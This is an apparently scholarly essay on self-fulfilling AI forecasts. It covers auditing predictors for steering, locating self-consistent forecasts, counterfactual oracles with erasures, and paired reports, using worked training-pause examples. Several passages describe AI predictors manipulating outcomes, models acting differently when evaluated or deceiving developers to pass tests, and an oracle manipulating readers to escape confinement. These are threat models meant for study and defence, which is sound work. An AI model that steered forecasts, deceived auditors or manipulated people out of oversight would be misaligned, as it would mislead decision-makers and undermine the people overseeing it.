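In a second experiment, Hudson took predictors that had already learned to steer and tried to train it out of them. Making two slightly different versions of the same model compete got rid of the steering faster and more completely than just removing the reward for it. Making a model compete with an exact copy of itself worked no better than removing the reward.

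This is good evidence that competition removes a motive, but competition doesn't reveal what would happen after an answer the system never gives. If both predictors make the same error about how the labs would react to a forecast of 0.5, and the system never announces 0.5, their scores will be equal and nothing will correct the error. The decision-maker also has to describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, so the predictor can still nudge the diner towards a cheap meal by predicting that the diner won't enjoy it. A forecast that depends only on whether the labs "respond" to an announcement would leave room for the same kind of manipulation.

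### What an auditor can check

An auditor, like the developers, usually can't observe the true reaction curve, but can still test some properties of a good estimate without it.

The easiest test uses settled facts. The auditor asks the Predictor whether a lab had reserved computing power by last month, supposing first that the system outputs 0.1 about the pause and then that it outputs 0.9. The two replies should be the same. If they differ, the Predictor is treating its own output as evidence, and its reaction curves will be wrong even for questions that no forecast can influence.

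To check the shape of the reaction curve, the auditor needs cases where the correct curve is known. One such case is a simulated market whose traders follow a written rule. The auditor can compute its reaction curve and compare it with the Predictor's estimates at every value of q, including values the system would never release. The staged cases that Bengio and colleagues suggest for training would also work if the developers kept some of them out of the training data. Passing this test shows that the Predictor can handle a reaction when it has the rule, which is easier than predicting how rival labs will behave.

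The training records should also show that the developers finalized the training data before the run, and that nobody chose between saved versions of the model by checking how released forecasts had turned out.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a direct test for steering. Researchers ask a model which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, first telling it that they will try to do whatever it says, and then that they will ignore its reply. If the model leans towards simple experiments only when told its answer will be followed, it may be choosing futures that it can predict easily.

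Even an honest system may give different replies. It might say 0.2 if the labs will act on its forecast about the pause, and some other number if they will ignore it. The test is more informative when many answers would be equally true if followed, as with the choice of experiment, because accuracy then gives no reason to favor the simple ones.

Wording is a bigger nuisance. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial AI agents identical data and asked whether it could be used to time investments. The only difference was one added sentence about what earlier research had suggested. The share of positive conclusions changed a great deal:

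| Agent | Sceptical sentence | No added sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Suppose an auditor runs the followed-or-ignored test 100 times each way, and the model names a simple experiment in 70 runs when its answer counts and in 50 when it doesn't. The gap of 20 points has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is quite likely to be an incidental effect of the wording, though, since a single sentence moved these agents by 14 to 34 points. The auditor should therefore use several phrasings of each version, and add a third version with a sentence of similar length and tone that doesn't mention whether anyone will act on the reply.

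*Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) uses a similarly careful design to test whether language models change their scores when told what the scores are for. The models rate transcripts of earnings calls under two prompts, which are identical except that one discloses that the ratings will go into a forecast. An auditor could use almost the same design by asking the question about the pause with and without a line stating that the labs will read the answer.

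The older theory is ahead of the testing here. Oesterheld and colleagues studied equations and Hudson trained small networks, while the two 2026 experiments on language models test sensitivity to hints and to disclosed purposes, which is related to steering but not the same. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a model deliberately deceiving its developers could give the innocent reply in both conditions, so passing their test can't rule out deception. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can already sometimes tell when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior. Failing a followed-or-ignored test is therefore much more informative than passing one.

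## Finding every self-consistent answer

Once the Scaffold has an estimate of the reaction curve, it has to find every p where g(p) = p. For the training pause, this took a few lines of algebra because the curve was given by three formulas. A real Predictor provides only a list of points, and the solutions may lie between them.

### Scanning the whole curve

Self-consistent answers are easier to find using the gap, g(p) − p, which is how far the resulting risk exceeds the announced one. In the training-pause example, the gap is +0.10 at an announcement of 0, falls steadily to −0.10 at 0.4, climbs to +0.10 at 0.6 and falls again to −0.10 at 1. It crosses zero at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

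The Scaffold scans for neighboring points where the gap has opposite signs. It then tests the midpoint between them, keeps the half where the sign changes, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow an interval of 0.1 to about 0.0001.

Showing that the scan missed nothing is harder, since no list of points can rule out a narrow spike between two of them. The Scaffold has to assume something about the readers. For the training pause, it can start with the weak assumption that the labs are trackers, meaning that a higher announcement never lowers the risk. The announcements 0.3 and 0.4 lead to risks of 0.25 and 0.30. Anything announced between them leads to a risk of at most 0.30, which is less than the announcement, so there is no self-consistent forecast in that stretch. The same argument rules out the stretches from 0 to 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.7 and from 0.9 to 1. The six remaining stretches all touch 0.2,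 0.5 or 0.8, and ruling out extra answers there depends on the slope, which is how fast the risk rises with the announcement. If the slope stays below 1 or stays above 1 throughout a stretch, the risk minus the announcement moves in only one direction, so it passes through zero at most once.

If some readers are hermits, the curve may fall as well as rise, and the Scaffold needs a cap on its steepness instead. Suppose the gap can change by at most K for each unit of p. If the gap has the same sign at two points a and b, and the two sizes add up to more than K(b − a), it cannot reach zero between them. With K = 1, the gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 at 0.6 and 0.7 add up to 0.15, which is more than 0.1, so there is no self-consistent answer between those points. But the cap is a judgment about people, and a single reader who acts on a threshold can break it.

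Counting the crossings is an easy extra check. A continuous curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it crosses an odd number of times, not counting points where it touches the diagonal without crossing. A scan that finds two crossings has therefore missed at least one. An odd count doesn't prove that the scan found every crossing, because it may have missed an even number of them.

### What repeated revision misses

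A simpler method is to pick a number, work out the risk it would lead to, take that as the next number, and continue until the number stops changing. The result depends on the starting value:

| Starting value | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.209 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.8 |

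Each run ends at one correct forecast without showing that another exists. A system using this method would naturally start from its withheld forecast, here 0.35, so it would report 0.2 and never find 0.8. If the withheld forecast rose from 0.49 to 0.51 while the labs' reactions stayed the same, the reported forecast would jump from 0.2 to 0.8.

The slope of the curve at a crossing explains this. Close to a crossing, one revision multiplies the distance from it by the slope. At 0.2 and 0.8 the slope is 0.5, so each revision halves the distance, and both answers are stable. At 0.5 the slope is 2, so the distance doubles. A start at 0.52 goes to 0.54, 0.58 and 0.66, and 0.5 is unstable. (If the slope is exactly 1, the test is silent, and the Scaffold has to look at the curve on both sides.)

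A self-consistent forecast can also be unstable where g slopes downward. Suppose a regulator reacts so strongly to warnings that g(p) = 1 − 1.5p, with a floor of zero. A scan immediately finds the only self-consistent forecast, 0.4, where the slope is −1.5. Iterating from 0.5 instead gives 0.25, 0.625, 0.06 and 0.91, and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Revision can also be so slow that a forecaster stops before reaching a self-consistent answer. The bank-run curve of Oesterheld and colleagues has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where its slopes are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. A forecast that starts at 0.55 moves only to 0.538, so a forecaster who stops once the number changes by less than two percentage points would report 0.55. Further revision would have lowered it to 0.1.

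Developers of predictive models do much the same thing when they retrain on data that their last model influenced. Researchers call such models performative and measure the strength of the effect by a number ρ. For a single probability scored by squared error, ρ is the steepest slope of the reaction curve, whether the curve rises or falls. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the case where ρ is below 1. There is then exactly one fixed point, and retraining approaches it from any start, multiplying the distance by at most ρ each round. The search can therefore stop once it finds one self-consistent answer. Retraining can still be slow, since at a slope of 0.99 the distance takes 69 rounds to halve.

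Revision can also find the lowest and highest self-consistent forecasts if the curve is continuous and never falls. A run that starts at 0 climbs to the lowest, and a run that starts at 1 drops to the highest. For the training pause, these are 0.2 and 0.8. If both runs reach the same forecast, it is the only answer. Otherwise, the Scaffold can limit its scan to the range between the two.

### Whether to report the unstable answer

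The 0.5 in the training-pause example is as self-consistent as the other two forecasts, but it is fragile. If the labs suspect it is slightly understated and read it as 0.52, the risk becomes 0.54, so a two-point misreading produces a four-point error. If they read 0.2 as 0.22, the risk becomes 0.21, an error of only one point. A system that publishes weekly and adjusts each forecast to match the latest risk would also soon move away from 0.5.

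So 0.5 is a bad number to announce on its own, but it is still useful to the adviser because it is the tipping point. The labs' expectations drift towards 0.2 if they start below it and towards 0.8 if they start above it. An adviser who wants to arrange a joint commitment needs to know how far the commitment would have to move those expectations. A report can therefore list 0.5 and label it as the tipping point, so that readers don't mistake it for a third outcome where expectations might settle.

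### When a whole range qualifies

Bengio and colleagues describe a marker that takes one step left or right in each round. The chance of a step to the right equals the chance the system announces, but is never below 1/4 or above 3/4. Between those limits the reaction curve lies on the diagonal, so every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is self-consistent.

Revision doesn't help here because it only returns the forecaster's initial guess or the nearest end of the range. A start at 0.4 stays at 0.4, and a start at 0.1 moves to 0.25 and stops. A scan finds a gap of zero at one point after another, so the Scaffold reports the two ends of the range. The choice within the range greatly affects where the marker ends up, even though a system that always announces 3/4 and one that always announces 1/4 would have equally good records. Always announcing 3/4 moves the marker an average of half a step to the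 right per round, or about 50 steps in 100 rounds, while always announcing 1/4 moves it about as far to the left.

An exact overlap with the diagonal is probably rare outside such examples. But when an estimated curve stays within its margin of error of the diagonal, the Scaffold can't tell whether there is a range of answers, a single crossing, or several crossings, so it should report the range.

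### When nothing qualifies

Where the reaction jumps, there may be no self-consistent forecast, and a scan can detect this. At a true crossing, the gap changes sign and shrinks toward zero as the Scaffold zooms in. For the regulator who steps in only at accident forecasts of 0.5 or above, the gap also changes sign at 0.5, but it stays near +0.20 on one side and −0.20 on the other however closely the Scaffold zooms in.

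If the Scaffold releases the closest number anyway, it should also report the size of the mismatch, which can be large. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an event that is certain to happen if the forecast is 1/2 or less, and certain not to happen otherwise. The smallest possible mismatch for this event is 50 points. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

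Their remedy is to randomize. They use no-regret algorithms, which are learning methods whose average error over many rounds is hardly worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In this example, one such algorithm forecasts the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, it then forecasts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and gradually approaches 1/2. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the forecaster draws at random from all the forecasts such an algorithm has made, the mixture is stable on average, meaning that no single forecast would have had a noticeably lower expected error on the outcomes the mixture produced. They assume nothing about how people react, so the result holds even if outcomes jump as the forecast changes.

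In the regulator example, a forecaster could use a mixture, announcing 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chance. The regulator stays out after 0.49, leaving the risk at 0.7, and steps in after 0.51, lowering it to 0.3. The average announcement and the average risk are both 0.5. The expected Brier penalty is 0.254, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25 on the same outcomes.

However, the regulator sees a single number rather than the average, and whichever number it sees is wrong by 21 points. So for a one-off question, a separate forecast for each action still works better.

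### Many linked questions

The adviser may also want to know whether the government will make the training pause compulsory. The labs might rush to train before a law arrives, and the prospect of a breach might speed up the law. Suppose the risk of a breach is now 0.2 plus 0.6 times the announced chance of a law, and the chance of a law is 0.1 plus half the announced risk of a breach. The only pair of forecasts that would both be correct once announced is about 0.37 for a breach and 0.29 for a law.

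The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of questions. If the Scaffold tries eleven values for each probability, two questions need 121 queries, six need 1.8 million and ten need 26 billion. The sign test also stops working, because the gap is now a list of numbers, some positive and some negative.

Even when outcomes react to forecasts in a straight line, finding every self-consistent answer can be difficult, because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Each answer may be at 0, at 1 or in between, and each combination gives a different set of equations. With twenty questions, there are about 3.5 billion combinations.

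Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding even one approximately stable point is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1, even for squared error and straight-line reactions. This means there is probably no fast general method. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. The problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. The threshold is sharp. With a tolerance of 0.001 in the paper's measure of stability, a ρ of about 1.07 is enough to make the problem this hard. Efficient methods still exist for ρ just above 1, within a margin that shrinks with the tolerance.

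A second theorem in the same paper shows that the number of queries an algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the number of linked questions in the worst case, even if a rough answer will do. Each query returns what would follow from a given set of answers, and is the same kind of query the Scaffold sends to the Predictor. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

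These are worst-case results, so they don't show that five real questions about AI policy are intractable, but they do mean that no system can guarantee a complete list for every large set of questions. Finding every answer can also take much more work than finding one, which is all the theorems cover. Ten unrelated training pauses, each with three self-consistent forecasts, would have 59,049 self-consistent combinations. A Scaffold should therefore first split the questions into groups that don't affect each other and solve each group separately. If every reaction within a group is a tracker reaction, meaning that raising one announced probability never lowers any event's chance, every answer still lies between the results of a run started from all zeros and a run started from all ones.

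Mixtures avoid the hardness results, and they have recently become easier to find. Farina and Perdomo's earlier method may need a very large number of deployments, each of which means releasing a model and watching how people respond. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce this to roughly d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of adjustable parameters and ε is the tolerance. For ten linked probabilities and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 69 deployments, before constants and smaller factors. The algorithm uses each response to rule out part of the remaining space, then computes how much weight to give each model it tried. They also prove that for small tolerances no method can use many fewer deployments.

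The guarantee requires a convex loss, meaning an error penalty without separate dips, such as squared error. In some cases no mixture is exactly stable, but a mixture can come arbitrarily close.

A stable mixture isn't a list of self-consistent answers, and it may not lead to one. Farina and Perdomo show that if ρ is at most 1, the average of a mixture found this way is a stable forecast. In the training-pause example ρ is 2, so that result doesn't apply. Announcing 0.2 half the time and 0.5 half the time is perfectly stable, but the average, 0.35, is not self-consistent.

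### Self-consistent but uninformative

Research on performative prediction uses two standards for forecasts. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have a lower expected error on the outcomes that this one brings about. A single probability scored with a strictly proper scoring rule is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. A forecast is performatively optimal if no other forecast would have a lower expected error when each is scored on the outcomes it would bring about.

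Revising a forecast until it is self-consistent can lead to the worst possible expected score. Suppose announcing a forecast p makes the risk g(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, and revision leads there from any start. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.25, the same as a forecaster would get by saying 0.5 about everything. Announcing 0 leads to a risk of 0.125 and an expected penalty of 0.125, and every other announcement also scores better than 0.5.

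In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove that the only stable model for a problem can have the highest expected loss of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin. In some of these problems, the model's effect on the data is weak enough for retraining to converge. They compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, whose ideas seem right because everyone nearby repeats them. Perdomo similarly concludes that calibrated forecasts, which are stable under squared error, can have the largest expected error of any forecast.

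Announcing 0 scored well in the example above, but it was still wrong by 12.5 points, so a reader who wants to know the risk is better off with an accurate forecast of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues defend fixed points as a standard of honesty on similar grounds. They argue that without some limit on the gap between the reported and real probabilities, the real one could be much higher or lower, and nobody could safely base a decision on the report. They accept that honesty isn't the only thing that matters and that some fixed points are better than others.

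Expected error is therefore useful to know about an answer, but it is a poor reason to announce that answer. Miller and colleagues recommend that a forecaster first estimate how people react and then choose the model with the lowest expected loss. The Scaffold also starts by estimating how people react, and the estimated curve could be used either to find self-consistent answers or to minimize expected loss. Its log should therefore show that it solved g(p) = p and did not search for the lowest expected loss.

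### What to record for each answer

For the training pause, the record could look like this:

| Answer | Slope | Stable? | Starting beliefs that lead to it | Possible location if the curve is off by up to 0.05 | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | yes | below 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 2 | no | exactly 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | yes | above 0.5 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.16 |

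The starting beliefs show which answer the labs would move towards if they kept adjusting their expectations to the risk those expectations produce. They don't give the probability of reaching that answer, which would require knowing what the labs believe now. The boundary is also uncertain, because the curve could be off by up to 0.05. With an error that large, a start at the withheld forecast of 0.35 would still lead to the lower answer, but a start at the no-answer baseline of 0.45 could be right on the boundary.

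The Scaffold finds the possible locations by collecting every p where the estimated gap is no larger than the possible error. This is also a good test of whether the list is worth reporting. At an error of 0.05, the three answers remain separate. At 0.10, the ranges merge and cover everything from 0 to 1, because the estimated gap is never larger than 0.10. A system with such a rough estimate of the labs' reactions can't exclude any number, and listing 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would give the adviser a false sense of precision.

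For a continuous range of answers, the record needs to include the two ends and the slope just outside them. Where no answer exists, it needs to include the position of the jump and the smallest mismatch. It should always state which announcements the Scaffold queried and the assumptions made about the curve between them, so that an auditor can check whether another answer might have been missed.

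## Forecasts for an answer that is published, withheld or ignored

The self-consistent forecasts for the training pause, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, are all conditional on the system publishing its answer and the labs acting on it. The adviser may also want to know how likely a breach would be without the forecast's influence, but that risk depends on why the forecast has no influence.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

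Besides keeping its answer secret or openly declining, the system may show the labs an answer that they ignore, or one that they act on. Each of these four conditions needs its own question:

| Condition | Question for the system: how likely is a breach if... | Risk in the example | When anyone can observe the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | the Scaffold deletes your answer and nobody learns of the question? | 0.35 | whenever the system keeps an answer secret |
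| Openly declined | you visibly refuse to answer? | 0.45 | whenever the system refuses |
| Shown but ignored | the labs see your answer and do what they would have done without it? | 0.35 | almost never |
| Published and acted on | you were to output q? (asked for many values of q) | 0.20 for q = 0.2, 0.275 for q = 0.35 | only for the number announced |

A system can observe at most one of these outcomes for a single question. Over many questions, it can collect outcomes for secret answers, refusals and published forecasts, but not for ignored forecasts, because nobody can order the labs to be unaffected by what they read. The labs do ignore obscure commentators, but a trusted system can't make itself obscure to collect those outcomes.

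The withheld forecast and the forecast if ignored are both 0.35 here, but the second is easier to get wrong. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so if they do, something strange is probably going on. Suppose again that a lab has an even chance of having reserved computing power, and that the risk is 0.6 if it has and 0.1 if it hasn't. A lab that has made up its mind pays less attention to forecasts, so suppose the labs ignore the answer 30% of the time with a reservation and 10% of the time without one. Learning that they ignored it then raises the chance of a reservation to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%, and the risk to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475. To get 0.35, the system has to treat the ignoring as an intervention rather than as evidence, which leaves the chance of a reservation at 50%.

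In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for forecasts on the assumption that the output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. They warn that this assumption must not contradict the system's data. If the data include news stories quoting last week's forecast, the probability that nobody saw that forecast is zero. Any probability conditional on nobody having seen it is then zero divided by zero, so any number would satisfy the training objective. A system with a hidden goal could exploit that freedom, so it is safer to ask for the withheld forecast before publishing anything.

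### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to train a system to give withheld forecasts. They assume the worst about it: it is superintelligent, it cares only about its reward, and at least one of the answers it could give would get its readers to release it from confinement. Switching it off for good before anyone reads the answer would remove its motive to manipulate them, but also its motive to answer well. Their counterfactual oracle gets the second motive back by occasionally destroying an answer, which they call an erasure:

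1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers without knowing whether an erasure will follow.
3. A random draw decides. Usually there is no erasure, so the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.
4. Occasionally there is an erasure, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

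The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. If erasures happen with probability ε, the expected reward is ε times the expected score in erased cases. Since ε is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect which answer is best. In erased cases nobody reads o, so F can't depend on it. The oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

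In the training-pause example, the risk in erased cases is 0.35 whatever the oracle answers, assuming that nobody notices the erasure. The expected Brier penalty is 0.2275 for answering 0.35, 0.35 for answering 0 and 0.65 for answering 1. The honest forecast of 0.35 therefore scores better than 0 and 1, which were the best forecasts when the system was scored on published answers.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the same design as a coin flip between two modes.

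In read mode, people see the answer but the reward is always zero, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. In reward mode, it has that incentive, but nobody sees its answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* concludes that the oracle never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world at the same time. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the actual world next to a second world where nobody reads the answer, and only the second world affects the reward.

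The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the unread answers are scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after the answer is erased. For the training pause, the automatic system would need an exact definition of a breach and a reliable way to detect one.

The method also needs many questions. Estimating a risk of 0.35 with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 91 erased cases. If the system erases one answer in twenty, getting those cases takes roughly 1,820 questions about similar pauses. For a one-off question, the oracle has to generalize from erasures on other topics.

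### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. When nobody sees the forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. When the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company makes 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It predicted each company's profit from the company's identity and learned only from erased cases.

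The paper plots two error curves against the number of erasures. The squared error in erased cases falls to zero, so the network learns what profits are when the forecast doesn't disturb them, but the error for published forecasts never reaches zero, however long the training lasts.

The arithmetic explains why. If b is the undisturbed profit, publishing b leads to a profit of 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b. A self-consistent forecast p has to satisfy

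p = 0.7b + 0.6p, so 0.4p = 0.7b, so p = 1.75b.

| Undisturbed profit (withheld forecast) | Profit if the oracle publishes that number | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 19.5 | 26.25 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

If the questions cover all the companies equally often, a perfectly trained oracle's published forecasts have an average squared error of about 19, which corresponds to a typical miss of more than 4 units of profit.

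The forecasts still rank the companies correctly, because multiplying every profit by 1.3 doesn't change their order. An investor who only wants to know which company will do best can use the withheld forecasts as they are. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" when answering it doesn't change which answer is best. If the adviser asks which lab will resume training first after the pause, the question might not be top answer preserving, because naming one lab could push a different one into going first.

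The experiment confirms that training on erased cases produces forecasts for a withheld answer, but it doesn't test resistance to manipulation. The network was too simple to plan, each company had only one self-consistent forecast, and an erasure had no effect of its own.

### Erasing the answer only inside the model

Real erasures deprive people of answers they may need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids this by moving the erasures into the system's model of the world. The system learns a model of the real world, where people read its answers. It then builds a second model, the planning world, which is the same except that people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real one.

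Users therefore get every answer, but the system has to predict the effect of a blank screen, which it may never have observed. One solution is to blank the real screen occasionally, which reintroduces Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures. Holtman also suggests using records of times when people received an answer to a different question, since that answer would have told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. For the training pause, the system could study how the labs behaved in weeks when it answered only questions about chip prices.

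These two solutions could give different numbers. In weeks when the system talked about chip prices, the labs had no sign that anyone had asked about the pause, so those records suggest the withheld forecast of 0.35. A blank screen after a question about the pause looks like a refusal, which leads to a risk of 0.45. The designer must decide which of the two the planning world should contain.

### When the erasure has effects of its own

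The same problem affects real erasures, because the oracle learns what tends to happen after an erasure, including any alarm the erasure causes. If the labs notice half of the erasures and treat them as refusals, the oracle will learn a risk of 0.40, which is not the correct risk for either a secret answer or an open refusal.

Announcing in advance that erasures are random would help, and so would labeling them so that nobody mistakes one for a refusal. The Scaffold could also ask some questions itself, which would be cleaner still because nobody would be waiting for the answers or notice if they stayed secret.

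People may also respond to an erasure by asking again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Suppose that after an erasure the adviser asks again with probability r, and the second answer is always published. If both answers are the same number o, it has to satisfy

o = (1 − r) × 0.35 + r × g(o).

| Chance of asking again after an erasure | Answers the oracle could give |
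|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.23, 0.52 or 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 |

Occasional repeats only distort the answer. Once the adviser repeats a question more than about 71% of the time, the oracle again has several answers to choose from, which the erasures were meant to prevent. A ban on repeats may be hard to enforce. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want answers to all their questions, and to repeat or rephrase those whose answers are erased.

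### When there are several oracles

The adviser doesn't have to ask the same system again if a rival has already published a forecast. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own answer but that everyone will see the other's. The pair therefore ends up at a fixed point, where both give an answer that would come true if people read it.

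The two oracles in effect carry out the repeated revision that a single forecaster might use, though nobody chose this procedure. With the training-pause curve, they end up at 0.2 if the first oracle announces 0.35, and at 0.8 if it announces 0.55.

If two firms each erase 5% of their answers independently, they both erase their answer to the same question in only one case in 400. They could share one random draw so that they always erase both answers together, but this requires rivals to cooperate and doesn't cover human forecasters or prediction markets.

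Changing the imagined world is another option, but each version has a drawback:

- If the oracle assumes that it doesn't exist, it may predict that people would build another one and ask that instead.
- If it assumes that nobody can build an oracle, the loop disappears, but so does much of the resemblance to the real world. Rubi and Johannes think that such a world could still produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. They also know of no way to train a system for it.
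- If it assumes that a simple stand-in answers instead, there is only one correct forecast. Suppose the stand-in always announces 0.3 for the training pause. The oracle then predicts 0.25, and publishing that leads to a risk of 0.225. The result depends on the stand-in, so somebody has to choose it.

Hubinger and colleagues are also generally pessimistic about asking a model to assume that people ignore its output, partly because the model may predict that those people will read other predictors' output. The withheld forecast is therefore most reliable where one system dominates, or where the question is too specialized for anyone else to have answered.

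### Does a withheld forecast describe the right world?

Heitzig's more basic objection is that someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the assumption that nobody will read it is false from the start. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, a forecast made on that assumption describes the wrong situation. In the training-pause example, an adviser who reads 0.35 plans for a risk of 35%, but the labs have read the same number, which lowers the actual risk to 27.5%.

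This is a good reason not to present a withheld forecast as a prediction of what will happen. It is a weaker reason not to report one at all, because people often need forecasts based on assumptions they intend to make false. A warning that a bridge will collapse without repairs is useful because someone may then repair it. Holtman similarly argues that people who ask an oracle to identify future dangers want its predictions to be self-defeating.

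Zezulka and Genin argue for such forecasts in public decisions in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*. They discuss predictions that help officials or doctors decide who gets a scarce good, such as job training or a hospital bed. They think the decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each available decision. They use "counterfactual" for these outcomes, not for what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

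One of their examples comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. Patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk of death, but only because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors started admitting only patients with a high predicted risk, they would send the asthmatics home.

An invented example shows how the choice of forecast matters. Suppose asthmatic patients have a 5% risk of death in hospital and a 30% risk at home, and doctors currently admit all of them. Once doctors have a single forecast p, they admit a share 4p of these patients, up to 100%. The average risk then becomes 0.30 − p, so the self-consistent forecast is 0.15.

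| Forecast that the doctors receive | Share admitted | Resulting risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the withheld forecast) | 20% | 25% |
| 15% (the self-consistent forecast) | 60% | 15% |
| 30% at home, 5% in hospital | 100% | 5% |

The self-consistent forecast is accurate, but it leaves 40% of the patients at home, where their risk is 30%. Zezulka and Genin object to self-consistent forecasts because the forecaster achieves accuracy by keeping the doctors confused enough to produce mediocre results.

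The withheld forecast does even worse. It is low because it assumes that doctors will carry on as usual, but publishing it changes what they do. The case for counterfactual forecasts therefore supports stating which action each number assumes, not publishing the withheld forecast on its own. "30% at home" also describes a situation the doctors will avoid, but they can't mistake it for a prediction of what they will do.

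Forecasts for each action can also settle disputes. In a second example, based on a recent case in Austria, officials disagree about which unemployed workers should get places on training courses. Some want to help those at the highest risk of long-term unemployment, while others think the money would be wasted on them. Both sides can cite a "high risk" label, because it can mean "unless you help" or "whatever you do". In Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to help high-risk workers more, and that giving them priority narrowed the gap between men and women without raising long-term unemployment overall. A single risk score could not have revealed this, but forecasts of what would happen with and without training could have.

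The argument depends on Zezulka and Genin's stated assumption that the report may change which decision people make, but not what follows from each decision. The assumption fails if doctors become complacent after reading that a patient will do well in hospital, or if the patient overhears an alarming forecast and responds less well to treatment. Zezulka and Genin consider such effects small when the people making decisions don't also carry out the treatment and the forecasts stay private or are shared with patients carefully.

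Neither condition holds for the training pause. The labs read the forecast, make the decisions and carry them out, and the effect of one lab's decision depends on what the others now expect. An adviser can ask for the risk with and without a joint public commitment, but publishing those two numbers may change how much the labs trust the commitment, so she still needs a forecast that accounts for the effects of its own publication.

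### Paired reports

A paired report gives two labeled forecasts, one without the answer's influence and one with it. The difference between them is the estimated effect of publishing the answer.

Suppose the regulator whose warnings follow the curve g(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p issues warnings only in response to forecasts. The forecast if ignored is then 0.6, and the self-consistent forecast is 0.4. If the regulator sees only "40%", it may decide that the danger is modest and skip the warnings, in which case the risk will return to 60%. If it sees "60% if you do nothing, 40% with the warnings we expect you to issue", it can tell that its warnings lower the risk by 20 percentage points.

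For the training pause, the withheld forecast gives the adviser a common reference point for everything the system could do:

| What the system does | Risk of a breach | Change from a secret answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer secret | 0.35 | none |
| Openly refuses | 0.45 | +0.10 |
| Publishes 0.35 without explanation | 0.275 | −0.075 |
| Publishes 0.2 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Publishes 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
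| Publishes 0.8 | 0.80 | +0.45 |

The risk differs by 60 points between the lowest and highest self-consistent forecasts, so the adviser can see that the labs' reaction to the forecast matters more than anything else in the table. If the difference were only a few points, she could use the withheld forecast and ignore the labs' reaction.

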